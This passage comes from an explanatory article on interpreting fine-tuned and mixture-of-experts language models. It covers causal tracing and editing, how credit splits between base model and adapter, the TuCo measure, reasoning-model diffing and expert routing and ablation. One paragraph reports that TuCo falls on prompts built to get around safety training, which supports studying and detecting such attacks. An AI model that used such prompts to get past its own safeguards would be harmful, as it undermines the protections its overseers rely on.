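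Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's initial margin was small, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "small" after seeing some of the results. A successful intervention on 18 neurons therefore shows that changing those neurons is enough to change the answer, but changing other neurons might have worked just as well.

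### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Patching can also seem to show where a model stores a fact. The best-known method, causal tracing, compares a normal run with one that has random noise added to the vectors for the sentence's subject. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers where this recovers the most probability are supposed to store the fact.

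If so, those layers should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could produce correctly. It used ROME, a method that makes a model output a new "fact" by changing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME's designers had chosen a fairly early layer partly because causal tracing gave high average scores there.

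For individual facts, the tracing scores barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing score and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. That could be part of the reason, since it leaves little variation for tracing scores to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the layer explained much less of the variance, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing scores added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the larger gains came when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a scrambled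 subject, which is very close to what causal tracing measures.

Hase and colleagues suggest, without rejecting causal tracing, that it shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can override that information. A transformer builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

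The layer that causal tracing identifies can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on GPT2-XL with different sentences about the Eiffel Tower. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and a sentence calling the tower the most iconic structure in the city to layer 20. Two sentences about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a larger study than these few examples. If the pattern holds, causal tracing could identify a rough region of the network but not a single layer that stores the fact.

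Benz and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the model after an edit. Before the edit, GPT2-XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the leading candidate at layer 42. After they edited layer 17 with ROME, the model answered "Germany", which was already the leading candidate by layer 24. At least in this one case, the edit seems to have changed how the model reaches its answer, rather than replacing one stored birthplace with another.

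## Separating the base model's contribution from the adapter's

An adapter is simpler to ablate than a neuron, because switching it off leaves a working model. Comparing results with and without the adapter measures how much it adds to this particular base model. But it doesn't show how to divide the credit for an answer that needed both the adapter and the base model, or whether the adapter added a new capability or drew out one the base model already had.

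### Separate at each matrix, mixed at the output

The two contributions are easy to separate at a single weight matrix, where the base contributes Wx, the adapter contributes BAx, and the output is their sum. But x comes from earlier layers, whose outputs the adapter has usually changed, so even Wx depends partly on the adapter.

Suppose a network has two layers, and each multiplies its input by a number. The base's numbers are 2 and 3, and the adapter adds 1 to each. For an input of 1, the base alone gives 6 and the adapted network gives (2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 12. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

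- 2 × 3 = 6, from the base in both layers
- 2 × 1 = 2, from the base and then the adapter
- 1 × 3 = 3, from the adapter and then the base
- 1 × 1 = 1, from the adapter in both layers

So 5 of the 12 came through both the base model and the adapter, and no further calculation can assign that 5 to either one. With 32 layers there would be about 4.3 billion terms, and only two would involve the base alone or the adapter alone. Real networks also have nonlinear steps between their matrices, so their outputs don't split into such a sum.

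Zuo, Huang and Wang looked for this mixing in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model (*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, 2026). They put adapters only on the attention heads, then ablated each attention block and each MLP in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed. The MLPs accounted for 58.4 percent of the total effect, although none contained an adapter.

That figure probably includes much work the MLPs would have done anyway, because ablating a whole block also removes the base model's contribution. The same layers' scores in the base model, with no adapter, correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with their scores after training. A cleaner experiment replaced each block's output with its output from a run with the adapter switched off. Zuo and colleagues report that this also showed the adapter's effect passing through the MLPs. An engineer who looked only at the matrices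 that have adapters would therefore miss much of what the adapters do.

### Dividing the credit for a score

Suppose a base model scores 5 out of 100 on a test, and 90 with an adapter. The adapter alone scores 0 because it is only a correction to the base's weights.

Removing the base lowers the score by 90, and removing the adapter lowers it by 85. These credits add up to 175 for a score of 90 because 85 of the points need both components and are counted twice. The Shapley value averages each component's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added, which gives the base (5 + 90)/2 = 47.5 and the adapter (0 + 85)/2 = 42.5. With two components, this always gives each one the score it achieves alone plus half of the rest. The nearly even result here comes from that equal split and doesn't measure which component contributed more.

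It also depends on comparing the base model with no model, a choice people rarely face. A developer who wants to know whether extra pretraining was worthwhile would compare the base model with an earlier checkpoint. For example, the earlier checkpoint might score 3 alone and 40 with the adapter.

| | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3 | 40 |
| Current base | 5 | 90 |

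There are now 87 points to divide. The base's improvement adds 2 points without the adapter and 50 with it, so its Shapley value is 26. The adapter adds 37 points to the earlier checkpoint and 85 to the current base, so its Shapley value is 61. The base previously got slightly more credit than the adapter and now gets less than half as much, although nothing about the current system has changed. Anyone who quotes such a split therefore has to state the reference.

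The developer must also decide whether to apply the existing adapter to the earlier checkpoint or train a new one on it. An adapter trained on the current base may work badly on an older one, which would exaggerate how much the base's improvement mattered.

The split of credit between the base model and the adapter sometimes hardly depends on which is counted first. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained new adapters at 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 105 billion tokens of pretraining, average accuracy on 17 tasks was 0.33 without an adapter and 0.45 with one. For the finished base model, the figures were 0.62 and 0.74. Always giving each task's most common answer would score 0.30. The extra pretraining therefore added 0.29 with or without an adapter, and the adapter added 0.12 at either checkpoint.

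### TuCo

A benchmark score covers many answers, but a developer may want to know how much fine-tuning contributed to one of them. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a measure for this, short for Tuning Contribution. It works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save the input to every layer.
2. Feed each of these inputs to the same layer of the pretrained model. Its output is the pretraining component.
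3. Subtract this from the fine-tuned layer's output. The difference is the fine-tuning component.
4. Add up each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt. Call the totals P and F.

The measure is then

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖F‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in F. The split at each layer is exact for any kind of fine-tuning, and the calculation takes about as long as running the model twice.

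The ratio is harder to interpret than the split. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0. The base model's first layer adds 4 and its second adds half of its input, so the stream ends at 6. After fine-tuning, the first layer adds 5 and the second adds 1.5.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Pretraining component | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
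| Fine-tuning component | 1 | −1 | 0 |

TuCo is 0 here, although fine-tuning changed the result from 6 to 6.5. The fine-tuning components cancel out, and the remaining increase of 0.5 counts as pretraining because it comes from the base's second layer responding to a number that fine-tuning had already changed. If the fine-tuning component in layer 2 were −1.5 instead, the result would be 6, the same as without fine-tuning, but TuCo would be about 7 percent.

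Nuti and colleagues see sensitivity to internal changes as an advantage, because fine-tuning can alter what happens inside a model without changing the next word. They also prove that if a ratio like TuCo stays small at every layer, the final states of the two models must be close. But TuCo uses only the final totals, so that guarantee doesn't apply to it. A large component can also point in a direction that has no effect on which word comes next.

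The best evidence that the fine-tuning component matters is that scaling it changes models' behaviour. Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25, and found that increasing it by a quarter made Llama 2 13B agree with Christian beliefs 24 percent more. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to act as an agreeable assistant, and the base model might have supplied the beliefs it associates with one. So the result doesn't imply, as they took it to, that such beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data.

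TuCo also tends to be lower on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and lower still when those prompts succeed. For Llama 2 13B, a successful prompt had a lower TuCo than an unsuccessful one in 87 percent of pairs. This fits the idea that such attacks work by weakening the influence of fine-tuning. But a TuCo of 8 percent doesn't mean the base model would have given 92 percent of the same answer. A developer would have to run the base model to find out how it would have answered.

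### One vector for every input

Gröger and colleagues divided up the adapter's own output instead. If z is the input to a weight matrix and μ is the average input over many prompts, then

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The first part is a vector that is the same for every prompt. The second part varies with the prompt and averages to zero. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 18 models and 26 benchmarks, then ran each model with only one of the two parts. Seventeen of the benchmarks were tasks with correct answers, such as answering science questions and sorting news articles by topic. The other nine tested behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the prompt.

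On the 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85 percent of the accuracy that LoRA had added, and the varying part alone kept 61 percent. These figures add up to 146 percent, so the effects of the two parts overlap a lot, and the 85 percent can't be the constant part's share of the credit.

The comparison also depends on how one estimates the constant. Gröger and colleagues took μ from the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer. When they averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the order reversed. The last column below gives the Shapley value of the constant part as a percentage of LoRA's gain.

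| Where μ comes from | Constant part alone | Varying part alone | Credit to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 85% | 61% | 62% |
| All tokens of the prompt | 70% | 93% | 38.5% |

Two other ways of removing the constant left 84 and 75 percent of the gain. The constant part is therefore nearly sufficient to produce the gain, but the experiments don't show that it is necessary.

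Gröger and colleagues also report that adapters push the model's internal states in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the mean direction. But an untrained adapter with random weights reaches 0.84, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the agreement probably comes from a large component that the model's internal states share across inputs, whatever the adapter does.

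Gröger and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they trained a constant directly instead of extracting one from a LoRA adapter. Their "shift adapter" adds one learned vector after each layer, the same for every input and token. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it has 43,008 trainable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

Across the 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 for the base models. The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method typically got 82 percent right too, compared with 51 percent expected by chance.

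A constant vector contains no information about the question, so if the model with a shift adapter answers two questions differently, the frozen base model must have computed the difference. For these tasks, an adapter doesn't need to do any computation that depends on the question.

### Whether the base already held the capability

Gröger and colleagues conclude that a base model already has the capacity for the tasks people adapt it to, and that adaptation only makes the model use it. Their own benchmarks include a good test of this conclusion. In a cipher task, the model had to replace the first letter of its input according to an arbitrary key. In a lookup task, it had to answer with one of 26 unrelated words, depending on the input's first letter.

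No base model could have learned these rules in pretraining, because the experimenters made them up. Yet the constant part of LoRA kept 74 percent of the gain on these two tasks (84 percent for the cipher and 64 percent for the lookup). This is less than on the other behaviours, but far too much for the constant part's share of the gain to measure what the base model had learned in pretraining. A constant can hold new information, since shift adapters stored about 200 entries in a separate experiment with larger tables.

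Gröger and colleagues averaged shift adapters trained on 24 different tables, which kept what the adapters had in common and blurred the individual entries. With this average vector alone, the model answered as if it were looking something up, but invented the entry 98 percent of the time. When they added a second vector trained on a particular table, the model gave that table's real entries. They conclude that the base supplies the ability to look things up and the adapter supplies the content. That seems right, so a correct answer depends on both, and the adapter contributed something the base did not have.

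They also suggest that a better test is whether the gain extends to cases the training examples didn't cover. When they trained shift adapters on only 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup task, the models got 28 percent of prompts right for those letters and 0.1 percent for the other 18, so the adapters had stored individual entries. By contrast, 32 examples were enough for 83 percent of the full gain on styles such as answering in French, measured on new questions. That is too few examples to teach a model French, so the ability must have come from the base model.

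The gains on the 17 tasks support the same conclusion. Accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics rose from 0.51 to 0.98, and much of that gain could come from learning which labels to use. On medical entrance exams, which require factual knowledge, accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.54.

If the base model already has an ability, a good prompt should bring it out. On four of the tasks, putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, while LoRA raised it by 0.17. The adapter may therefore have added something the base model lacked, though better prompts might close the gap.

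Two further experiments found cases where LoRA did more than a constant could:

- **Counting vowels.** Gröger and colleagues made up six rules for sorting lists of invented words into three groups. Before any training, they checked whether a simple linear formula could read the right group from the base model's internal states. Shift adapters learned only the rules that passed this check. Counting vowels failed it, and shift adapters stayed near the chance level of 0.33 in the two models where they also tried LoRA. A large LoRA adapter reached 0.55 and 0.52.
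- **Early checkpoints.** After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make OLMo-2-7B answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. Neither the constant part nor the varying part could do this alone. After 105 billion tokens, the constant part was enough for 37 to 40 scripts. The scoring checked the script and filtered out very short or repetitive answers, but did not check whether the text was good Thai.

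The same kind of adapter can therefore bring out an ability in one model and help to create it in another. Comparing the shift adapter with LoRA can help to show which has happened. If the shift adapter matches LoRA on cases that its training examples didn't cover, the ability probably comes mostly from the base model. If LoRA does much better, it may be adding something, although the shift adapter could also have trained badly.

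### Looking inside the difference

Comparing scores doesn't reveal what fine-tuning changed inside the model. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained an interpretable copy of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models. They kept the base model's MLPs and added a transcoder beside each one. Transcoders are networks with few active features, and researchers also use them for attribution graphs. The MLP and transcoder together have to reproduce what the fine-tuned model does, so each transcoder feature describes part of the change from fine-tuning rather than the model as a whole.

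Most of the analysis concerns a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning transcripts from its larger model R1. The fine-tuned model's answers are much longer than the base model's, and it often writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When a language model sorted the features, only about 9 percent were directly related to reasoning behaviour. Around 48 percent looked like ordinary language features, and 37 percent concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code.

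Hu and colleagues traced the hesitation to 5,623 features, about 2.5 percent of the total. Some of them raise the probability of words such as "Wait". The others respond only to the fixed formatting at the start of a conversation. Removing both groups had these effects:

- The word "wait" went from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens.
- Answers became about half as long.
- Accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks, but fell from 26 to 20 percent on a hard mathematics competition.

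Adding just these two groups of features to a version of the model with the base's MLPs brought the hesitation back in full. Adding either group alone had much less effect, so the groups act somewhat like the inputs to an AND gate.

In one example, the model wrote "Wait" right after finding the correct answer, 70. The attribution graph showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 or from any feature that checks answers. The features that produced "Wait" relied mainly on what the base model had already computed, so fine-tuning seems to have linked a new response to existing internal signals. The base model might still do some checking that this method would not detect.

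The transcoders also cover only changes to the MLPs. The reconstructed model uses the fine-tuned model's attention layers, so any changes there remain unexplained. Keeping those attention layers but restoring the base model's MLPs removed nearly all of the reasoning behaviour, so the attention changes were not enough to produce it, though they may still be necessary.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

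The model in that study learned by imitating transcripts. R1 itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The dispute over whether fine-tuning teaches or elicits extends to reinforcement learning. One reason to suspect it elicits is that the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward.

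In a 2025 experiment cited by Gröger and colleagues, Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only one constant vector per layer, and matched fully trained reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. Constant vectors can store new content, as the lookup tables showed, but a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information per attempt. So it seems more likely that the vectors put the model into a state where it used methods it already had. Sinii and colleagues thought that using the same vector for every input might limit performance, so harder problems could need more than constant vectors.

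Another approach is to give the base model many attempts. Suppose it solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and after reinforcement learning it succeeds 80 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the base model would have a 99 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, which suggests that it could already produce the solution before the training. But a correct final answer may be luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of hitting it within 1,000 attempts. An evaluator therefore needs to check the working as well.

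Even with careful checking, the two views can describe the same result. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model will complete the proof about 60 percent of the time, even though no single step is new. Reinforcement learning has added a capability if the term means something a system can do reliably, but the base model already had it if a rare success is enough.

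There is also evidence that later training does more than draw out what is already in the base model. *Finetuning with Sampling*, described earlier, found problems that a base model never solved but a fine-tuned model often did. Long reinforcement learning runs can also take a model beyond its base. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a method the original base would almost never have tried can become common enough to earn rewards. An experiment that succeeds with a small change to the base shows that a small change was enough for those benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about a long run on harder problems.

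### Tracing a fine-tuned answer to pretraining data

When the base model supplied the ability, someone may want to know which pretraining documents it came from. Ordinary influence functions can't separate the two stages of training. Like SOURCE, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* tries to do so. It adapts the influence formula by treating fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

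fine-tuning loss + (α/2)‖θ − θₚ‖²

Here θₚ stands for the pretrained parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If removing a document would have moved θₚ, the penalty pulls the fine-tuned parameters along with it. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature c, they move by α/(c + α) times as much. With α = 0.1, about 91 percent of the shift survives fine-tuning if c is 0.01, but only 2 percent if c is 5. This leads to the score

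∇L(q)ᵀ (Hₜ + αI)⁻¹ Hₚ⁻¹ ∇L(z)

for a pretraining document z and a query q. From right to left, the document's gradient and the curvature Hₚ describe how the document affected the pretrained model. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss, Hₜ, determines how much of that effect survives, and the query's gradient converts it into an effect on the answer.

Developers don't usually fine-tune with such a penalty. The paper justifies assuming one by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the weights of two real models. The change was at most 8 percent of the size of the original weights in one model and about 1 percent in the other. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it, since short training can also keep the weights close to their original values. The method covers full fine-tuning. With an adapter, removing a pretraining document would change both the frozen base and the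 adapter later trained on top of that base.

On a fact-tracing test with BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned model, the two-stage score was more likely than keyword search or an ordinary influence function to find the sentences that state a fact. This advantage mostly disappeared unless damping was very light, and even the best results were far from perfect.

In another example, a fine-tuned model with about three billion parameters answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that they are not a tradition in China, and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the nineteenth century. The article could still have made the wrong answer more likely, because it mentions fortune cookies and Chinese restaurants together. But the search considered only articles similar in meaning to the question, so it would probably have returned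 something about fortune cookies even if the influence scores were poor.

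## What the record of a route through experts shows

As the German example showed, a record of the route identifies which components ran, but not which one held the capability. Researchers have tested how far this applies to the experts inside a model by removing experts and forcing tokens onto different routes.

### How a router chooses

In a mixture-of-experts model, a group of small MLPs, the experts, replaces the single MLP in most or all layers. Every token still goes through the same attention layers, and some models also have shared experts that process everything. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give the usual procedure for one token at one layer:

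1. The router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix, which gives a score for each expert.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
3. It turns the selected scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score.
4. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs:

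y = Σ gⱼ fⱼ(h)

Here gⱼ is the weight of expert j and fⱼ(h) is its output. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the router selects the first two and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models skip the rescaling in the third step. In OLMoE, a small open model, the weights of the selected experts add up to only about 0.4.

A router can choose among separate adapters once for the whole question. *EKT-Router* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions a robot might face about images and video. It picks one of three LoRA adapters on a shared model and can also select outside information, such as a depth estimate. Other routers choose between complete models.

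### What the log contains

A log from a mixture-of-experts model lists the experts selected for each token at each layer, and sometimes their scores or weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects eight per token in each layer, so the log for 100 tokens has 38,400 entries.

The record of a route doesn't include the experts' outputs. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output might be close to zero. The weights alone can therefore make an expert look more important than one that contributed far more. For example, an expert with a weight of 0.7 and an output of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07 to the residual stream, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5 adds a vector of length 1.5.

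The log also omits what the unselected experts would have produced and everything the attention layers and other shared parts did. Ruan and colleagues' system keeps a fuller record, including the predicted value of each route and the source of any outside information. They say such records show where a decision was made, but that finding the cause of a wrong answer still requires matched comparisons.

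### From route to capability

The tempting argument is that expert E processed the input and the answer was right, so E held the capability. This needs two further premises:

- **A substitute would have failed.** If the model would have given the same answer with another expert in E's place, the answer did not depend on E in particular.
- **E did the work itself.** E might only have triggered a computation in layers that every input goes through.

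Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. Their logs are identical and show every question going through expert E. In each system, an engineer replaces E with a matched expert, one that the router uses about as often and whose outputs are about as large. One system now gets 79 questions right, and the other gets 35.

The substitute did almost as well as E in the system whose score fell to 79, but in the system whose score fell to 35, it led to 45 fewer correct answers overall than E did.

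Even the fall to 35 does not establish that E worked out the answers. E might add the same vector for every chemistry question, and later shared layers might respond to that vector by retrieving the right fact. This is realistic, since constant vectors did as well as LoRA adapters on average in the tests described earlier. When a router chooses between complete models, the chosen model does all the computing, so the only uncertainty is whether another model would have done as well.

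### What routers respond to

Routers seem to send each kind of problem to its own expert only loosely, which weakens the argument. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the fact that the router only multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, so two tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and mostly the same experts. Very different vectors can also get similar scores, so sharing experts doesn't mean that two tokens have similar vectors. Explaining why a token went to an expert is therefore at least as hard as explaining the model's internal vectors, which researchers do not yet know how to do in general.

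Wang and colleagues compared the experts used for different models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to two different problems did. If the route identified the mathematics a solution required, solutions to the same problem should have shared more experts.

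Wang and colleagues also found that the route for a prompt can be a poor predictor of the route for the answer. In its later layers, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used identical sets of experts for a difficult exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon. The routes diverged once the model began answering the question. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on answers.

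In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what each expert's inputs have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into interpretable features like those of a transcoder. For every expert in a layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, and they grouped all the features by meaning. Each expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups, compared with one group if the expert had a single subject and about 17 if features were assigned at random. One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

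One possible reason is load balancing. During training, the router tends to end up relying on a few experts, so developers often add a penalty for uneven use. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because they rarely appear together.

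RouterInterp turns the features into a written description of each expert, which a language model then uses to predict when the router will select that expert. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting "selected". The descriptions therefore capture a good deal about routing but also miss a lot. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often processes Spanish text will have many other roles, so taking part in a task does not show that an expert specialises in it.

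Herbst and colleagues see more order. They argue that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. But Lasy and colleagues note that the test used strongly activating examples and equal numbers of positive and negative ones, so always predicting "active" would score 0.67. The two studies also describe different things. Herbst and colleagues look for text where an expert has a large effect on the residual stream, while RouterInterp describes when the router selects the expert. An expert could be selected for a wide range of inputs but have a large effect for only a few of them.

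The expert may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside experts by the size of their contributions on each kind of text, such as code or medicine, and selected the top 6.25 percent. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while different kinds shared only 15 to 24 percent. The neurons specific to one kind of text were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other kinds. Between 13 and 23 percent of experts held 66 to 83 percent of these specific neurons, and the router tended to favour those experts for that kind of text. This helps explain why researchers differ on whether they find specialized experts.

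In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed tokens across several layers and found that those with the same sequence of top experts usually had related meanings, even in different languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took one path before a type in Python code, another when it introduced a list or explanation, and a third between hours and minutes. This suggests that a path is a better clue to what a token is doing than any one expert, though it still records only where the token went.

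### Removing experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing records predict the effect of removing an expert. At 200 positions in a text, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, such as how often the router used it. They then restored it, removed the lowest-ranked active expert, and compared the increases in loss. They repeated this for four statistics at five layers in each of three models. No statistic reliably predicted which removal would increase the loss more in any of the 60 combinations.

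The routing weight for the particular token, the most specific number a log is likely to contain, predicted the effect of removing an expert in only one of 15 tests, at the last layer of OLMoE. These results show that an expert's rank in the log is weak evidence of its importance. They do not prove that the statistics are useless, because each test used 200 positions and could have missed small effects.

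The main reason seems to be redundancy. In six of OLMoE's layers, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts, one layer at a time. In the five earlier layers, this raised the average loss by no more than 0.083, equivalent to an 8 percent drop in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a drop of about 35 percent. Most of that increase came from a minority of tokens, since the median rise was below 0.02. A few answers can therefore depend heavily on the removed experts without the average showing it.

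Removing a larger group of experts can reveal more. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. They used the routing record to pick six families of 16 experts each that seemed to specialize in mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. They fixed these choices before removing any experts. They then blocked each family, so that the router had to select other experts, and compared the damage with the damage from blocking 16 random experts. To count as a specialized module, a family had to meet two conditions: blocking it had to harm performance on its own subject more than blocking random experts did, and do at most a third as much damage to any other subject.

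Only the Arabic family met the strict statistical rule. Blocking its 16 experts raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with a threshold of 0.64 from the random groups. The largest effect on another language was 0.43. This is good evidence that the remaining experts could not adequately replace them on Arabic text. It does not show that the 16 experts contain the Arabic vocabulary or grammar, because shared layers might depend on their output.

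The other results depended on the measure. Blocking the code family made code much harder for the model to predict but did not change its score on 60 programming problems. Blocking the mathematics family lowered scores on both mathematics and general reasoning, yet the family looked specialized when measured by the probability of the correct solution. A looser rule would have admitted three families instead of one, with the Spanish family passing by only 0.002 and the code family missing by 0.009.

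The grouping of experts may also matter. Each family seems to contain the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so this grouping could have hidden a specialized path through differently numbered experts.

Athmaram and colleagues tried a much smaller removal on tokens that followed their natural routes. At one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they removed a single expert that the model used for a concept such as religion, and compared this with removing a matched expert. Over 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts about religion, the probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than with the control, but the confidence interval included zero. For clock times, the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98 percent, which left little room for a drop. A single expert may be too small a part of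 the path to have a clear effect, or other parts may make up for its loss, as in self-repair.

Removing a single expert has had clear effects in a very different model. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Their router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in direction to each token. Given the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model assigned "brain" a probability of 15.6 percent, which fell to 3.9 percent when they removed one expert in a late layer.

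That figure comes from one prompt, but they also tested groups of prompts. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7 percent, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names by 23.2 percent. Blocking experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but that is a weak control because each layer has 1,024 experts, so a random one would seldom have been in use.

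Editing an expert gave better evidence that the expert itself produced the behavior attributed to it. Each expert in this model can add only multiples of one fixed vector, and Ternovtsii and Bilak worked out which words that vector makes more likely. When they replaced the place-name expert's vector, the probability of place names fell by 45.8 percent on relevant prompts and did not change on others. This design makes specialization unusually easy to find. A full-sized expert can add many different vectors, so the result may not hold for large models.

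### Forcing a route

Forcing a token onto a new route tests whether the route alone can change the output. Athmaram and colleagues found each concept's target path by running a few example words through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recording the most common top expert at every layer. They then added a fixed bonus to those experts' scores so the router selected them for other text. The experts still received the token's own vector as input.

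Forcing colons in Python code onto the path for clock times made the model write strings of digits instead of type names. Digits made up 79.2 percent of the output, about nine times the 8.7 percent without any intervention. They were 44 times as common as with a random path, but that ratio overstates the effect because the random path itself lowered the share of digits to 1.8 percent.

Most of the example outputs were not times; one was "188108824081". Forcing the path therefore changed the form of the text but did not give the model the ability to tell the time. Any part of the model might have supplied the digits.

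A path for religion made English religion words more likely but barely changed the generated text. Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and measured English ones, so that it could not succeed just by repeating the words used to build it. It raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times the level with a random path, and to 12.4 times for a second list of words. Even after the increase, the words on the main list had a combined probability of only about 0.8 percent, or roughly one word in every 120 tokens.

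Digits may have become so common in the text because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the path for only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 8.5 to 21 percent, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised the share to 60 percent. Religion words probably don't have this effect on each other. Measuring only the text would have missed the effect of the religion path, and measuring only probabilities would have exaggerated it.

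Forcing an expert also raises its weight, and the bonus took this from about 0.42, which is normal for a top expert, to 0.96. At 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times the normal level, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Other experts matched for frequency of use or size of output did not reproduce the effect, so it depended on which experts ran as well as on their weight. The effect also varied between models. Compared with a random path, forcing the religion path made religion words 3.2 times as likely in one other model, 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE and 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

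### When the wrong adapter is worse than no router

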